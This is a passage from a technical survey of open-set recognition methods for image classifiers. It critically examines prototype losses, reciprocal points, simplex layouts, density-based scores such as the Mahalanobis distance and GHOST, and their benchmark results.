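Even when training pulled each class closer to its centre, known and unseen images lay at similar distances from the centres. Miller and colleagues measured how much the two distributions of distances overlapped with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 0 for distributions that never overlap and 1 for identical ones. Their loss reduced the coefficient from 0.41 to 0.32 on digits, but only from 0.98 to 0.91 on TinyImageNet. Two bell curves of equal width have a coefficient of 0.91 when their means are about 0.85 standard deviations apart. With that much overlap, any distance limit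 that accepts most known images also accepts many unseen ones.

The method also has limits when the threshold is strict. Miller and colleagues tested it with a larger network, using CIFAR-10 as the known data and some CIFAR-100 classes as the unseen data. With the threshold set to accept 1 percent of unseen images, the method accepted and correctly labelled 32.5 percent of known images, compared with 23.4 percent for softmax. A method by Dhamija and colleagues reached 43.3 percent, but it had trained on other CIFAR-100 images as examples of the unknown.

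### How strong the softmax baselines were

The softmax figures in the benchmark table are identical to those that *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) credits to a 2018 paper by Neal and colleagues, who used a small network. Miller and colleagues used the same architecture for their method but chose their own training schedule, so the gap between the columns may partly reflect better training. Sun and Dong list scores of 91.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and 82.6 percent on TinyImageNet for a later softmax network with a different architecture and retuned training. Both scores are higher than those of either prototype method.

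Results for nearly the same prototype method also vary between papers. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports an OSCR of 84.3 percent on CIFAR-10 for the 2018 version. This is higher than the 82.8 percent AUROC that Sun and Dong list for its successor, even though a single system's OSCR cannot exceed its AUROC. The discrepancy probably comes from differences in networks, training or class splits, which can evidently affect scores as much as some differences between methods do.

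The 2018 method also had trouble with unseen classes that closely resemble known ones. On a bird dataset, Sun and Dong report that its AUROC was 80.5 percent for the unseen species least like the known ones and 68.9 percent for the rest. The retuned softmax network scored 88.3 and 79.3 percent on the same two groups, though it again used a different architecture.

Cheng and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training softmax and prototype classifiers on the same kind of network, a ResNet-50, with 500 ImageNet classes. The top softmax probability gave an AUROC of 83.4 percent for detecting unfamiliar images, and the top prototype probability gave 83.8 percent. Training with learned distance thresholds raised the prototype network's result to 86.8 percent. But using the softmax network's largest logit instead of its top probability gave 87.8 percent.

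Prototypes did better when Cheng and colleagues froze the features of a pretrained transformer and trained only the final classifier. Prototypes with distance thresholds reached 91.2 percent, compared with 89.9 percent for the best of six scores computed from an ordinary linear classifier.

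## Arranging prototypes to leave room for unseen classes

Compact classes still leave a risk if unseen inputs land among them. *Spatial Location Constraint Prototype Loss for Open Set Recognition* traces the problem to the centre of feature space. A convolutional network's filters act as templates for patterns in the known classes, so an image produces large feature values when it matches them. If it matches none of them, the values are small and its feature vector lies near the origin. The prototype loss doesn't control where the prototypes go, so a known class can end up near the origin too.

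The evidence comes mainly from a network trained on digits that reduces each image to two features. After the network was trained with the prototype loss, three of its ten digit clusters overlapped with the features of unfamiliar images, which included photographs, house numbers and Japanese characters.

### Keeping the centre empty

The proposed remedy adds one more term to the training objective, the variance of the prototypes' distances from their own mean:

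$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\left(r_c - \bar r\right)^2$$

Here $r_c$ is the distance from prototype $c$ to the mean of all the prototypes, and $\bar r$ is the average of those distances. The term is zero when the prototypes lie on a sphere centered at their mean, which leaves the middle empty. The system still decides whether to reject an input by its distance to the nearest prototype.

The constraint doesn't quite match the argument for it. Inputs with only weak matches land near the origin, but the sphere is centred on the prototypes' mean because that made training easier. For example, prototypes at $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ all lie 1 unit from their mean, so the penalty is zero, even though the first is at the origin.

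The constraint raised AUROC over the published figures for the Convolutional Prototype Network, from 82.8 to 86.1 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 63.9 to 74.9 percent on TinyImageNet. When the researchers reran the older method with CIFAR-10 as the known data and four sets of unfamiliar photographs, the constraint improved F1 by only 0.8 to 2.4 points. AUROC and F1 aren't directly comparable, but some of the larger gains may come from differences in training.

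### Points for what a class is not

Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points*, start from the question "what is not a cat?" Each class $c$ gets a reciprocal point $P_c$, a learned point in feature space that stands for everything outside the class. The farther an input lies from the not-cat point, the more probable the label "cat":

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\gamma\|\varphi - P_c\|^2}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\gamma\|\varphi - P_k\|^2}}$$

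This is the prototype formula without the minus signs. Again $\|\varphi\|^2$ cancels, leaving a softmax layer with weight vector $-2\gamma P_c$ and constant $\gamma\|P_c\|^2$ for each class. If all the reciprocal points are equally far from the origin, the classifier is identical to one with a prototype at $-P_c$ for each class. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this loss, used alone, separates the classes linearly, as softmax does, and leaves the features of known and unseen classes overlapping.

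Any new protection must therefore come from the second part of the loss, which limits how far a training example of class $y$ may lie from its own reciprocal point:

$$\left(\|\varphi - P_y\|^2 - R_y\right)^2$$

The model learns the margin $R_y$. The classification loss pushes cat examples away from the not-cat point, while the margin loss keeps them at a moderate distance. Together, the losses are meant to arrange the known classes in a ring around the edge of feature space, with unseen inputs in the middle.

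Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition*, revised the method and called it ARPL. It subtracts the dot product $\varphi \cdot P_c$ from the distance used for classification, so that each class also points away from its reciprocal point. It also penalises an example only when it goes beyond the margin. With $d$ feature dimensions, the margin loss becomes

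$$\max\left(\frac{\|\varphi - P_y\|^2}{d} - R,\; 0\right)$$

The total loss is the classification loss plus 0.1 times this term. The method can also train a generator to produce images that a second network classifies as training data but whose features are equally far from all the reciprocal points. The classifier then learns to assign equal probability to every class for those images.

### What the margin limits

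Both papers claim that the margin indirectly bounds open space. Chen and colleagues reason that a class and its open space are complementary, so limiting the distance from known examples to the reciprocal point also limits the open space. But the margin loss is computed only from the features of known examples, so an unseen image can land outside the margin without affecting the loss.

The theorem in the ARPL paper doesn't close this gap. It states that when both losses are at their minimum, training examples of the other known classes lie within the margin of $P_c$. The proof is by contradiction. Every dog is within the margin of the not-dog point, so a dog beyond the margin of the not-cat point would be farther from not-cat than from not-dog, and the classifier would call it a cat. That would raise the classification loss, which was assumed to be at its minimum. The argument relies on the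 dog having a training label, so it can't apply to a raccoon. It also treats the two distances as the same, although only the one for classification includes the dot product.

The margin $R$ can also change during training. When an example lies beyond $R$, the ARPL loss can fall either by moving the example inwards or by increasing $R$, and no term in the loss penalises a large $R$.

The rejection rule creates a bigger problem. It scores an input by its distance to the farthest reciprocal point and treats higher scores as more familiar. Suppose the not-cat point is at $(-1, 0)$ and the not-dog point is at $(1, 0)$, with cats near $(2, 0)$ and dogs near $(-2, 0)$. Known animals are about 3 units from their reciprocal points, and an input at the origin is 1 unit from both. With a threshold of 2.5, the system rejects the origin, as intended. But it accepts $(100, 0)$, which scores 101, and $(0,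 100)$, which scores about 100. It rejects only a bounded area around the origin and accepts the rest of the plane. By the original idea of open space risk, this is worse than accepting a half-space. ARPL's dot product doesn't change this, because the squared distance grows faster.

The method can still work if unseen inputs gather near the origin. An upper limit on the distance would also bound the accepted region, but neither paper's scoring rule includes one. In *Adversarial Motorial Prototype Framework for Open Set Recognition*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2021) plotted the features of a digit network trained with ARPL and found that three of the four unfamiliar datasets tended to spread outwards. Their own method returns to ordinary prototypes and learns a margin around each one, rather than around a reciprocal point.

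### Results with reciprocal points

The table gives AUROC in percent on the six standard benchmarks, with the same small network architecture throughout. "Equal radius" is the variance constraint on prototypes.

| Benchmark | Equal radius | Reciprocal points | Reciprocal points with prototype loss | ARPL | ARPL with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.4 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
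| House numbers | 95.2 | 93.4 | 95.1 | 96.3 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.1 | 82.7 | 86.1 | 90.1 | 91.0 |
| 4 vehicles known, 10 animals unseen | 91.6 | 84.2 | 85.6 | 96.5 | 97.1 |
| 4 vehicles known, 50 animals unseen | 88.8 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 94.3 | 95.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 74.9 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.2 |

ARPL leads on every benchmark, but its OSCR is only 0.2 to 3.1 points above that of a retrained softmax network. When Chen and colleagues trained the 2020 method on a larger network, a Wide-ResNet, its AUROC rose from 82.7 to 90.1 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 68.8 to 80.9 percent on TinyImageNet. The *Supplementary Material for Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* shows smaller benefits at a fixed threshold, with F1 scores only 1.0 to 1.5 points above softmax at every level of openness from 18 to 49 percent.

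How much the margin term helped depended on the data. Chen and colleagues collected 320,000 photographs of 300 aircraft types and trained on 180 of them. Reciprocal points had an AUROC of 64.6 percent without the margin term and 83.1 percent with it, compared with 77.1 percent for softmax. On a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, the term made almost no difference (55.0 percent without it and 55.1 percent with it).

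Generated images helped more with unfamiliar styles than with unfamiliar classes. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, they raised ARPL's AUROC from 93.2 to 96.6 percent on images of house numbers, but only from 89.7 to 90.3 percent on CIFAR-100.

A digit network trained with ARPL also rejected colour photographs of house numbers. Chen and colleagues count this as a strength, but the photographs show the digits 0 to 9, so an open-set recogniser should label them. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) tested known and unseen classes together under a change of style, and ARPL did worse than standard methods for handling such changes.

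### Prototypes at the corners of a simplex

An engineer can fix the prototypes in advance, rather than learn their positions, by placing them at the corners of a regular simplex. The corners of this shape are all equally far apart, as in an equilateral triangle in two dimensions or a regular tetrahedron in three. They are also equally far from its centre, so centring the simplex on the origin keeps every known class away from the region where inputs that only weakly match the known classes are supposed to land.

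A regular simplex in $d$ dimensions has $d+1$ corners, and *Regular Polytope Networks* (2021) notes that no larger set of classes can be equidistant in that many dimensions. Keeping a thousand classes equidistant therefore requires at least 999 dimensions.

Late in ordinary training, the features of each class can shrink towards their mean, and the means can move towards the corners of a simplex. This is called neural collapse. Aditya, Kumar and Shigwan (2025) cite it in *UCDSC* as motivation for their medical image classifier, which pulls each class towards its assigned corner. They also push the features of 300,000 unrelated background images away from the corners, and penalise features of known classes that lie between corners. In *DMDSC*, Vishal, Aditya and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to rare diseases with margins that depend on how common each class is.

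### A ratio that tends to 1

UCDSC measures how far an input lies between corners with a ratio. Sharma and Mourya (2026), in *Beyond the Simplex*, analyse what happens when the same ratio serves as the rejection score:

$$U(\varphi) = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest prototype}}{\text{mean distance to the other prototypes}}$$

The system accepts an input if $U \le \theta$. $U$ is 0 at a prototype and 1 at the centre of a simplex, because all the distances there are equal.

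It also tends to 1 far from all the prototypes. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest prototype and $A$ the mean distance from that prototype to the others. By the triangle inequality, the mean distance from the input to the other prototypes is at most $r + A$, so

$$U \ge \frac{r}{r + A}$$

As $r$ grows, $A$ matters less and the right-hand side approaches 1. If the system accepts the input at a threshold $\theta$ below 1, then

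$$r \le \frac{\theta A}{1-\theta}$$

Every accepted point therefore lies in a ball of finite radius around some prototype. Since $U$ is continuous, the accepted region also includes its boundary and is therefore compact. With prototypes at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, the point $(0.5, 0)$ has a ratio of 0.33, $(10, 0)$ has 0.82 and $(1, 10)$ has 0.98. A threshold of 0.5 accepts only the first, and no accepted point lies more than 2 units from its nearest prototype.

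The theorem holds for any set of distinct prototypes, so compactness is not an advantage of the simplex. A plain limit on distance also gives a compact region. The ratio is convenient because it stays the same when all the features and prototypes are rescaled together, but the region can still be large. For eight classes on a simplex with $\theta = 0.5$, the accepted region along the line from the centre through a prototype runs from 0.43 to 2.33 times the prototype's distance from the centre.

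Sharma and Mourya also study balanced layouts, in which the prototypes average to zero and lie equally far from the origin. Points evenly spaced around a circle are one example. Balanced layouts exist in any space of two or more dimensions, so they can hold more classes than a simplex can. For a version of the ratio based on squared distances, the accepted region is exactly a union of balls, one for each class.

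### The false-acceptance bound

To estimate how many unseen inputs get through, Sharma and Mourya rescale every feature vector to the same length as the prototypes and assume that unseen inputs are isotropic, meaning that they point in all directions equally often. In high dimensions, a random direction is rarely close to any of a few chosen ones. This gives a bound on the false-acceptance rate, the share of unseen inputs that the system accepts:

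$$\text{false-acceptance rate} \le K e^{-(d-1)t^2/2} + K\delta, \qquad t = \frac{1-\theta^2}{1+\theta^2/(K-1)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest difference, over all directions, between the actual share of unseen inputs pointing close to a direction and the share expected under isotropy. If isotropy holds exactly, $\delta$ is zero and the bound falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 8 classes and a threshold of 0.5, $t$ is 0.724, and 27 dimensions are enough to keep the rate below 1 percent. Under exact isotropy, a similar bound holds without rescaling.

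This again applies the principle of indifference, to directions instead of volumes. A network learns directions that respond to features such as wheels, fur or fins, and an unseen animal will share some of these features with the known animals. If a tenth of unseen inputs point almost directly at one prototype, $\delta$ is about 0.1 and the bound for eight classes is at least 80 percent in any number of dimensions. Sharma and Mourya acknowledge that learned features can line up with the prototypes, and they recommend using the bound to compare dimensions, not to predict actual rates.

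Measuring $\delta$ is also difficult. In a simulation with 1,500 isotropic points in 16 dimensions, the estimate was 0.044, although the true value was zero. For eight classes, that error alone would add 35 percentage points to the bound.

They checked the exponential trend on 5,000 simulated inputs with four classes and a threshold of 0.2. The system accepted 10.5 percent of the inputs in three dimensions, 0.9 percent in five, and none in eight or more. The bound was much higher, at 66 percent in five dimensions and 17 percent in eight. Since the simulated directions were uniformly distributed, the test does not show whether real unseen classes behave this way.

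Another theorem concerns training with background images, as in UCDSC. Suppose the prototypes are all 10 units apart and training has pushed every background image at least 10 units from each of them. Every background image then has a ratio of at least 0.5. If every known training example lies less than 2.5 units from its own prototype, its ratio is below 0.5, so one threshold separates the two sets perfectly. Sharma and Mourya state that this result covers only the images used in training and does not guarantee that unseen classes will be rejected.

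### Tests on photographs and medical images

Sharma and Mourya then trained ResNet-18 networks with eight-dimensional features for five tests, each with five random splits. Two tests used four CIFAR-10 classes as known data and either 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes as unseen data. A third divided CIFAR-100 into 80 known and 20 unseen classes. The other two used medical images from the MedMNIST collection. BloodMNIST had four known and four unseen types of blood cell, and PathMNIST had six known and three unseen types of colon tissue.

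They compared ordinary softmax training with training that placed prototypes on a simplex, in a fixed balanced layout, or in learned positions that started from that layout. They trained without background images, then applied up to 11 familiarity scores to the same features. The table gives AUROC in percent. ODIN softens the softmax probabilities and slightly alters the input to raise the network's confidence, then uses that confidence as the score. The nearest-neighbour score compares an input with training examples instead of prototypes.

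| Test | Best result, ordinary network | Best result, any prototype network | Best score on learned prototypes | Ratio score on learned prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 unseen classes | 87.1 (ODIN) | 82.6 (learned, nearest neighbour) | 82.6 (nearest neighbour) | 63.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 unseen classes | 86.1 (ODIN) | 82.5 (simplex, largest logit) | 81.7 (softmax probability) | 60.4 |
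| CIFAR-100 | 72.2 (ODIN) | 70.4 (learned, nearest neighbour) | 70.4 (nearest neighbour) | 51.8 |
| BloodMNIST | 87.1 (softmax probability) | 87.4 (simplex, nearest neighbour) | 82.3 (softmax probability) | 71.6 |
| PathMNIST | 85.3 (ratio to class means) | 82.4 (balanced, nearest neighbour) | 82.0 (ratio) | 82.0 |

On the three CIFAR tests, the ratio scored 19 to 21 points below the best score on the same learned-prototype features, and on CIFAR-100 it was barely better than guessing. The features therefore contained information about novelty that the ratio did not capture. The exception was PathMNIST, where the best result came from applying the ratio to an ordinary network, with class means in place of prototypes. On BloodMNIST, the prototype networks had a small lead, but it was well within the variation between splits, which had a standard deviation of about 10 points.

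The CIFAR-100 test also shows that an overcrowded layout can reduce accuracy on known classes. A simplex for 80 classes needs 79 dimensions, so it could not fit in the eight available. The fixed balanced layout did fit, but the classifier using it labelled only 35.4 percent of known images correctly, compared with 61.0 percent for ordinary training. Letting the prototypes move restored accuracy to 61.1 percent.

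The false-acceptance bound is weak in eight dimensions. With four known classes and a threshold of 0.5, it allows the system to accept 75 percent of unseen inputs, even under perfect isotropy. The ratio might therefore work better in larger feature spaces, which these experiments did not test.

Prototype training helped the nearest-neighbour score a little. Compared with the same score on ordinary features, the best prototype layout gained 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 with 10 unseen classes, 2.1 on BloodMNIST and 0.5 on PathMNIST.

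## Generative class models: the density rejects, the class probability does not

A prototype gives a class a location in feature space. A generative model of class $c$ also estimates how the examples spread around that location, as a density $p(x \mid c)$. The argument for using such models in open-set recognition is that a density must integrate to one over the whole space, so a class with high density around its training examples must have low density almost everywhere else. An input from an unseen class can then have low density under every known class, and the system can reject it.

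This argument holds only if the system uses the densities themselves. If it uses them only to compute class probabilities, it has the same weakness as softmax.

### What Bayes' rule discards

Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\pi_c\, p(x \mid c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, p(x \mid k)}$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the prior, the fraction of known inputs expected to come from class $c$. The denominator is the overall density of known inputs at $x$. Dividing by it cancels any factor common to all the class densities, so the class probabilities would stay the same if every density at $x$ were a billion times smaller.

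Suppose two equally common classes have a single feature, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean $-2$ for the left-hand class and $2$ for the right-hand class.

| $x$ | Probability of the right-hand class | Overall density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $1 - 2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.0022 |
| 10 | $1 - 4 \times 10^{-18}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-15}$ |

The input at 10 is eight standard deviations from the nearer mean, and the density there is about 80 trillion times lower than at 2. It still gets the highest class probability in the table. The ratio of the two class densities is $e^{4x}$, so this generative classifier gives the same probabilities as a softmax classifier with logits $2x$ and $-2x$.

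When the classes have unequal spreads, Bayes' rule can favor the class whose mean is farther from the input. If the right-hand class has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the left-hand class is more probable only between $-6.3$ and $-0.3$. The broader class is more probable everywhere else, including far out on the left. An input at $-10$ is 8 units from the left-hand mean and 12 from the right-hand one, but Bayes' rule gives the right-hand class a probability above 0.99999. With many features, the class with the largest variance in a given direction is the most probable far out in that direction. Distant inputs will therefore tend to be assigned to a class with varied training examples.

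The simplest fix is to reject inputs whose overall density falls below a threshold. In the equal-spread example, a threshold of 0.052 accepts 95 percent of known inputs and rejects everything more than 3.65 units from zero. It also accepts the midpoint, where the two classes are equally likely, so rejecting ambiguous inputs still requires Chow's threshold on the class probability.

### An explicit unknown class

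The other repair keeps Bayes' rule but adds a class for unseen inputs, with its own prior $\pi_u$ and its own density $u(x)$. If $p(x)$ is the overall density of known inputs, then

$$P(\text{unknown} \mid x) = \frac{\pi_u\, u(x)}{\pi_u\, u(x) + (1-\pi_u)\, p(x)}$$

Suppose the engineer expects 5 percent of inputs to be unseen and spreads them evenly between $-50$ and $50$, which gives $u(x) = 0.01$. In the equal-spread example, the probability of "unknown" is 0.3 percent at 2, 19 percent at 5 and 89 percent at 6. At 10 it is about five parts in a trillion below 100 percent. "Unknown" becomes more probable than all the known classes together at 5.45 units from zero.

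Wherever $u(x)$ is flat, this rule is the same as a density threshold, here 0.00053. Choosing a density threshold therefore means implicitly choosing a prior and a flat density for the unseen inputs. Adding an unknown class with a fixed score of zero, as Cheng and colleagues did in their prototype network, implies the same assumption in feature space.

In this example, raising the prior from 5 to 50 percent only moves the boundary from 5.45 to 4.45. The assumed density matters more. At $x = 60$ the flat density is zero, so the system assigns probability 1 to the known classes, although the input lies 58 standard deviations from the nearest mean. The system accepts 11 percent of unseen inputs if they are spread evenly from $-50$ to $50$, as assumed, but 93 percent if they cluster around 4 with a standard deviation of 1.

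The width of the flat density also matters a great deal when there are many features. Suppose the known class is the one from the earlier example, with 100 independent features, and the unseen inputs are spread evenly over a 100-dimensional box. Doubling the box's sides divides the flat density by $2^{100}$, which raises the largest accepted squared distance from the class mean by 139, about ten times the standard deviation of the squared distances of known inputs. The engineer cannot use the training data to choose between the two boxes.

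### The unknown prior in face recognition

A sphere has a finite surface, so a uniform density on it needs no arbitrary limits. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) uses such a density in systems that compare a face, voice or text with a gallery of known identities or topics. The method scales each feature vector to length 1, which places it on the sphere. Each known class has a density that peaks at its prototype and falls with the angle from it. Unknown identities have a uniform density over the sphere and a total prior of one half.

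The paper uses this prior in every experiment and cites earlier work for the claim that its value matters little. The formula makes that plausible. If one prototype is much closer than the others, changing the prior $\pi_u$ shifts the required cosine similarity by the change in $\log\frac{\pi_u}{1-\pi_u}$ divided by $\kappa$, which measures how tightly a class clusters. With $\kappa = 100$, raising the prior from 50 to 90 percent raises the required similarity by only 0.022. This calculation does not test the assumption that unknown faces are spread evenly over the sphere.

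The MPRisk method does not change the system's decisions. It ranks them by how likely they are to be wrong, so that a person can check the doubtful ones. For an accepted input, the risk is the probability of "unknown" plus the probabilities of the known classes other than the one assigned. For a rejected input, it is the total probability of the known classes. If the model's probabilities were right, no other score computed from the same features could better separate wrong decisions from correct ones. On the face benchmark IJB-C, however, the unadjusted risk detected wrong decisions with an AUROC of 0.81, while distance from the acceptance threshold reached 0.87. The probabilities must therefore be inaccurate, though the result does not show whether the flat density or another part of the model causes the error.

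Erlygin and colleagues raised the AUROC to 0.89 by weighting the kinds of risk separately, with weights tuned on examples of the system's mistakes. The weights therefore depend on which mistakes are included. On questions from Yahoo Answers, nearly all the errors were rejections of known topics. The tuned score had an AUROC of 0.90 for detecting those errors, but only 0.20 for detecting unknown topics that the system had accepted, which is much worse than guessing.

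A flat density can also lead the model to reject poor images of known people. A blurred photograph may land far from the prototype of the person it shows, and the model then gives "unknown" a probability near 1. MPRisk adds a penalty for rejecting images that the network marks as low in quality. The penalty helped only a little on IJB-C, and most of the improvement came from tuning the other weights.

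### Gaussians fitted to network features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted densities to the features of networks that had already been trained with softmax. They give each class a Gaussian with its own mean $\mu_c$ and let all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary in each direction and how they vary together. The familiarity score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

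$$M(x) = -\min_c\, (\varphi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\varphi(x) - \mu_c)$$

This distance measures a deviation relative to the usual variation in its direction. If one feature has a standard deviation of 3 and an independent one has 0.5, being 3 units off in the first adds 1 to the squared distance, and being 3 units off in the second adds 36. The score is the logarithm of the nearest class's density, apart from a constant and a factor of two, so a threshold on it bounds the accepted region in feature space.

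The justification starts from the fact that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give a softmax classifier, because the term $\varphi^\top \Sigma^{-1} \varphi$ cancels in Bayes' rule, just as $\|\varphi\|^2$ cancels for prototypes. Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a softmax network "might also follow" such Gaussians. But a softmax classifier doesn't imply Gaussian features. Multiplying all the class densities by the same function of $x$ leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so infinitely many sets of densities fit the same classifier. The Gaussian assumption therefore has to be checked on data. There is indirect evidence for it, since a classifier that chose the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as softmax.

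The full method adds two steps. It changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, which tends to separate known from unfamiliar images. It also computes scores at several layers of the network and sums them with learned weights. The table shows the effect of each step for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, with thresholds set to accept 95 percent of known images.

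| Score | House numbers accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| with pixel changes | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| with several layers | 8.6% | 98.4% |
| with both | 3.6% | 99.1% |

The plain density score does better than softmax but much worse than ODIN. The additions account for most of the gain, and Lee and colleagues tuned them with 1,000 images from the known dataset and 1,000 from the dataset they were trying to detect. When they tuned with altered versions of known images instead, the share of house numbers accepted rose from 3.6 to 24.2 percent, and from 8.1 to 58.1 percent for a network trained on CIFAR-100. An engineer who does not know what unseen inputs will look like should expect something closer to the higher figures.

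Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, retested the method using only the last layer and tuned it once on a large general collection of images. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unseen data, its AUROC was 82.8 percent, compared with 87.3 percent for the top softmax probability. With the two datasets swapped, the AUROC was 59.9 percent for the method and 78.6 percent for the top softmax probability.

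### Correcting for feature length

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, investigated why the Mahalanobis score works very well on some networks and badly on others. They found that the Gaussian assumption often fails because feature vectors vary too much in length. High-dimensional Gaussian vectors all have nearly the same length. For example, vectors of 1,024 independent features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 have lengths of about 32, with a standard deviation of 0.7. In SwinV2-B, a transformer with 1,024 features, lengths varied far more than expected under the fitted Gaussians, both within and between classes.

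These variations distorted the score because images with long feature vectors got large distances and looked unfamiliar, while images with short vectors looked familiar, whether or not they belonged to a known class. This explains why the score had trouble with some very easy cases, such as a plain black image, which often activates few of the network's features and so gets a short vector and looks familiar.

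The correction divides each feature vector by its length, both before estimating the means and covariance and when testing new images. It does not require retraining the network. For SwinV2-B, it reduced a measure of how much the classes' variances differ from the shared variance from 0.26 to 0.12, so the shared Gaussian fits better. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that this network accepted, with thresholds set to accept 95 percent of ImageNet images.

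| Unfamiliar images | Largest logit | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes chosen for similarity to ImageNet's (SSB-hard) | 52.6 | 81.4 | 62.0 |
| Objects checked to be absent from ImageNet (NINCO) | 38.6 | 58.2 | 31.3 |
| Textures | 47.7 | 41.5 | 28.7 |
| General photographs (OpenImage-O) | 24.6 | 23.2 | 9.7 |
| Wild species (iNaturalist) | 13.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

Averaged over 44 networks and the same five collections, the correction reduced the share accepted from 42.5 to 34.9 percent, compared with 52.7 percent for the top softmax probability. The correction also fixed the failures on synthetic images. SwinV2-B had accepted more than a tenth of the images in 10 of 17 such tests, and afterwards passed all 17. The correction made three networks worse, two of them transformers whose feature lengths already behaved roughly as a Gaussian predicts.

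On SSB-hard, the collection closest to open-set recognition, the corrected score accepted more unseen images than the largest logit did. Better modelling of the known classes evidently helps less when unseen classes resemble them, since the features of the unseen classes may fall where the density of the known classes is high.

Dividing by length also makes the region unbounded, as switching to cosine similarity did for the Extreme Value Machine. This probably matters little for networks that end in a layer norm, which already limits the length of the features.

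A variant called relative Mahalanobis distance replaces the implicit flat density for unseen inputs with a broad Gaussian fitted to all the training features, ignoring their labels. The score is an input's squared distance to the nearest class minus its squared distance to the broad Gaussian. Müller and Hein found that this version accepted 38.9 percent of unfamiliar images after the length correction, 4 points more than the plain version. Even without the correction, the region it accepts is no longer bounded. If the class means are equal along a feature that varies independently of the others, the class Gaussians and the broad one have the same spread along it, so the score stays constant however far an input moves in that direction.

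### A separate spread for every class

GHOST, the method of Rabinowitz and colleagues, gives each class its own standard deviations instead of a shared covariance, and treats the features as independent. From the training images that the network labels correctly, it computes the mean $\mu_{c,j}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{c,j}$ of every feature $j$ for every class $c$. A new image first gets a label $\hat c$ from the largest logit. GHOST then adds up how many standard deviations each of its features lies from the mean for that class, and divides the logit by the total:

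$$s = \sum_{j} \frac{|\varphi_j - \mu_{\hat c,j}|}{\sigma_{\hat c,j}}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{z_{\hat c}}{s}$$

An image scores highly if its logit is large and its features are typical of the predicted class. In one of Rabinowitz and colleagues' examples, the network labels a photograph of another kind of shark as a hammerhead, but the photograph's features deviate from what is typical of hammerheads much more than a real hammerhead's do. The method's only setting to tune is the final threshold.

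On a large transformer trained on ImageNet, GHOST accepted 47 percent of NINCO images at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of known images, compared with 65 percent for the top softmax probability. Its AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.83 for softmax. On SSB-hard, GHOST accepted 62 percent of images and softmax accepted 75 percent. GHOST's correct classification rate also varied less across the known classes. With the threshold set to accept 10 percent of NINCO images, the standard deviation of the classes' rates was 21 percent of their average, compared with 45 percent for softmax. On a second network, with photographs of places as the unseen data, GHOST's AUROC was slightly lower than softmax's, at 0.827 compared with 0.832.

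The evidence that the features are Gaussian is weaker than Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest. They tested each of 1,280 features for normality in each of 1,000 classes and rejected it in 2.79 percent of cases, which they describe as expected at 95 percent confidence. But they used Holm's correction, which limits the chance of making even one false rejection to 5 percent, so about 35,700 rejections are far too many to attribute to chance. A small departure from normality may do no harm, but the quality of the approximation does seem to matter in practice. On DenseNet-121, an older network, the test rejected normality in 8.27 percent of cases, and GHOST performed poorly.

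They also describe the score as consistent with open-set theory because dividing by the total deviation lowers it for unusual features. This does not guarantee a bounded region, since the logit and the total deviation both grow in proportion to distance. Suppose a class has 100 features, each with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and its logit is their average. A typical member has a logit of 0.5 and a total deviation of about 80, so it scores 0.006. An input with every feature at 1,000 has a logit of 1,000 and a total deviation of 99,950, so it scores 0.010. The formula would therefore accept this input as more familiar than the typical member, although real networks may never produce such features.

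### A guarantee far from the data

Meinke and Hein attach densities to an ordinary classifier in order to prove that its confidence falls far from the training data. They model known images with a mixture of 100 Gaussians, $p_{\text{in}}$, and unfamiliar images with another 100, $p_{\text{out}}$. Both work directly on the pixels, and the unfamiliar examples come from a collection of 80 million small web images. If $q_c(x)$ is the network's softmax probability for class $c$, the corrected probability is

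$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{q_c(x)\, p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{1}{K}\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

This treats unfamiliar images as half of all inputs. It works like an explicit unknown class, except that the unknown's probability goes in equal parts to the $K$ known classes. The label stays the same, but where $p_{\text{out}}$ dominates, every class gets a probability close to $1/K$. Even if the network is completely certain, so that $q_c(x) = 1$, the formula gives

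$$P(c \mid x) \le \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + (K-1)\,\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)}\right)$$

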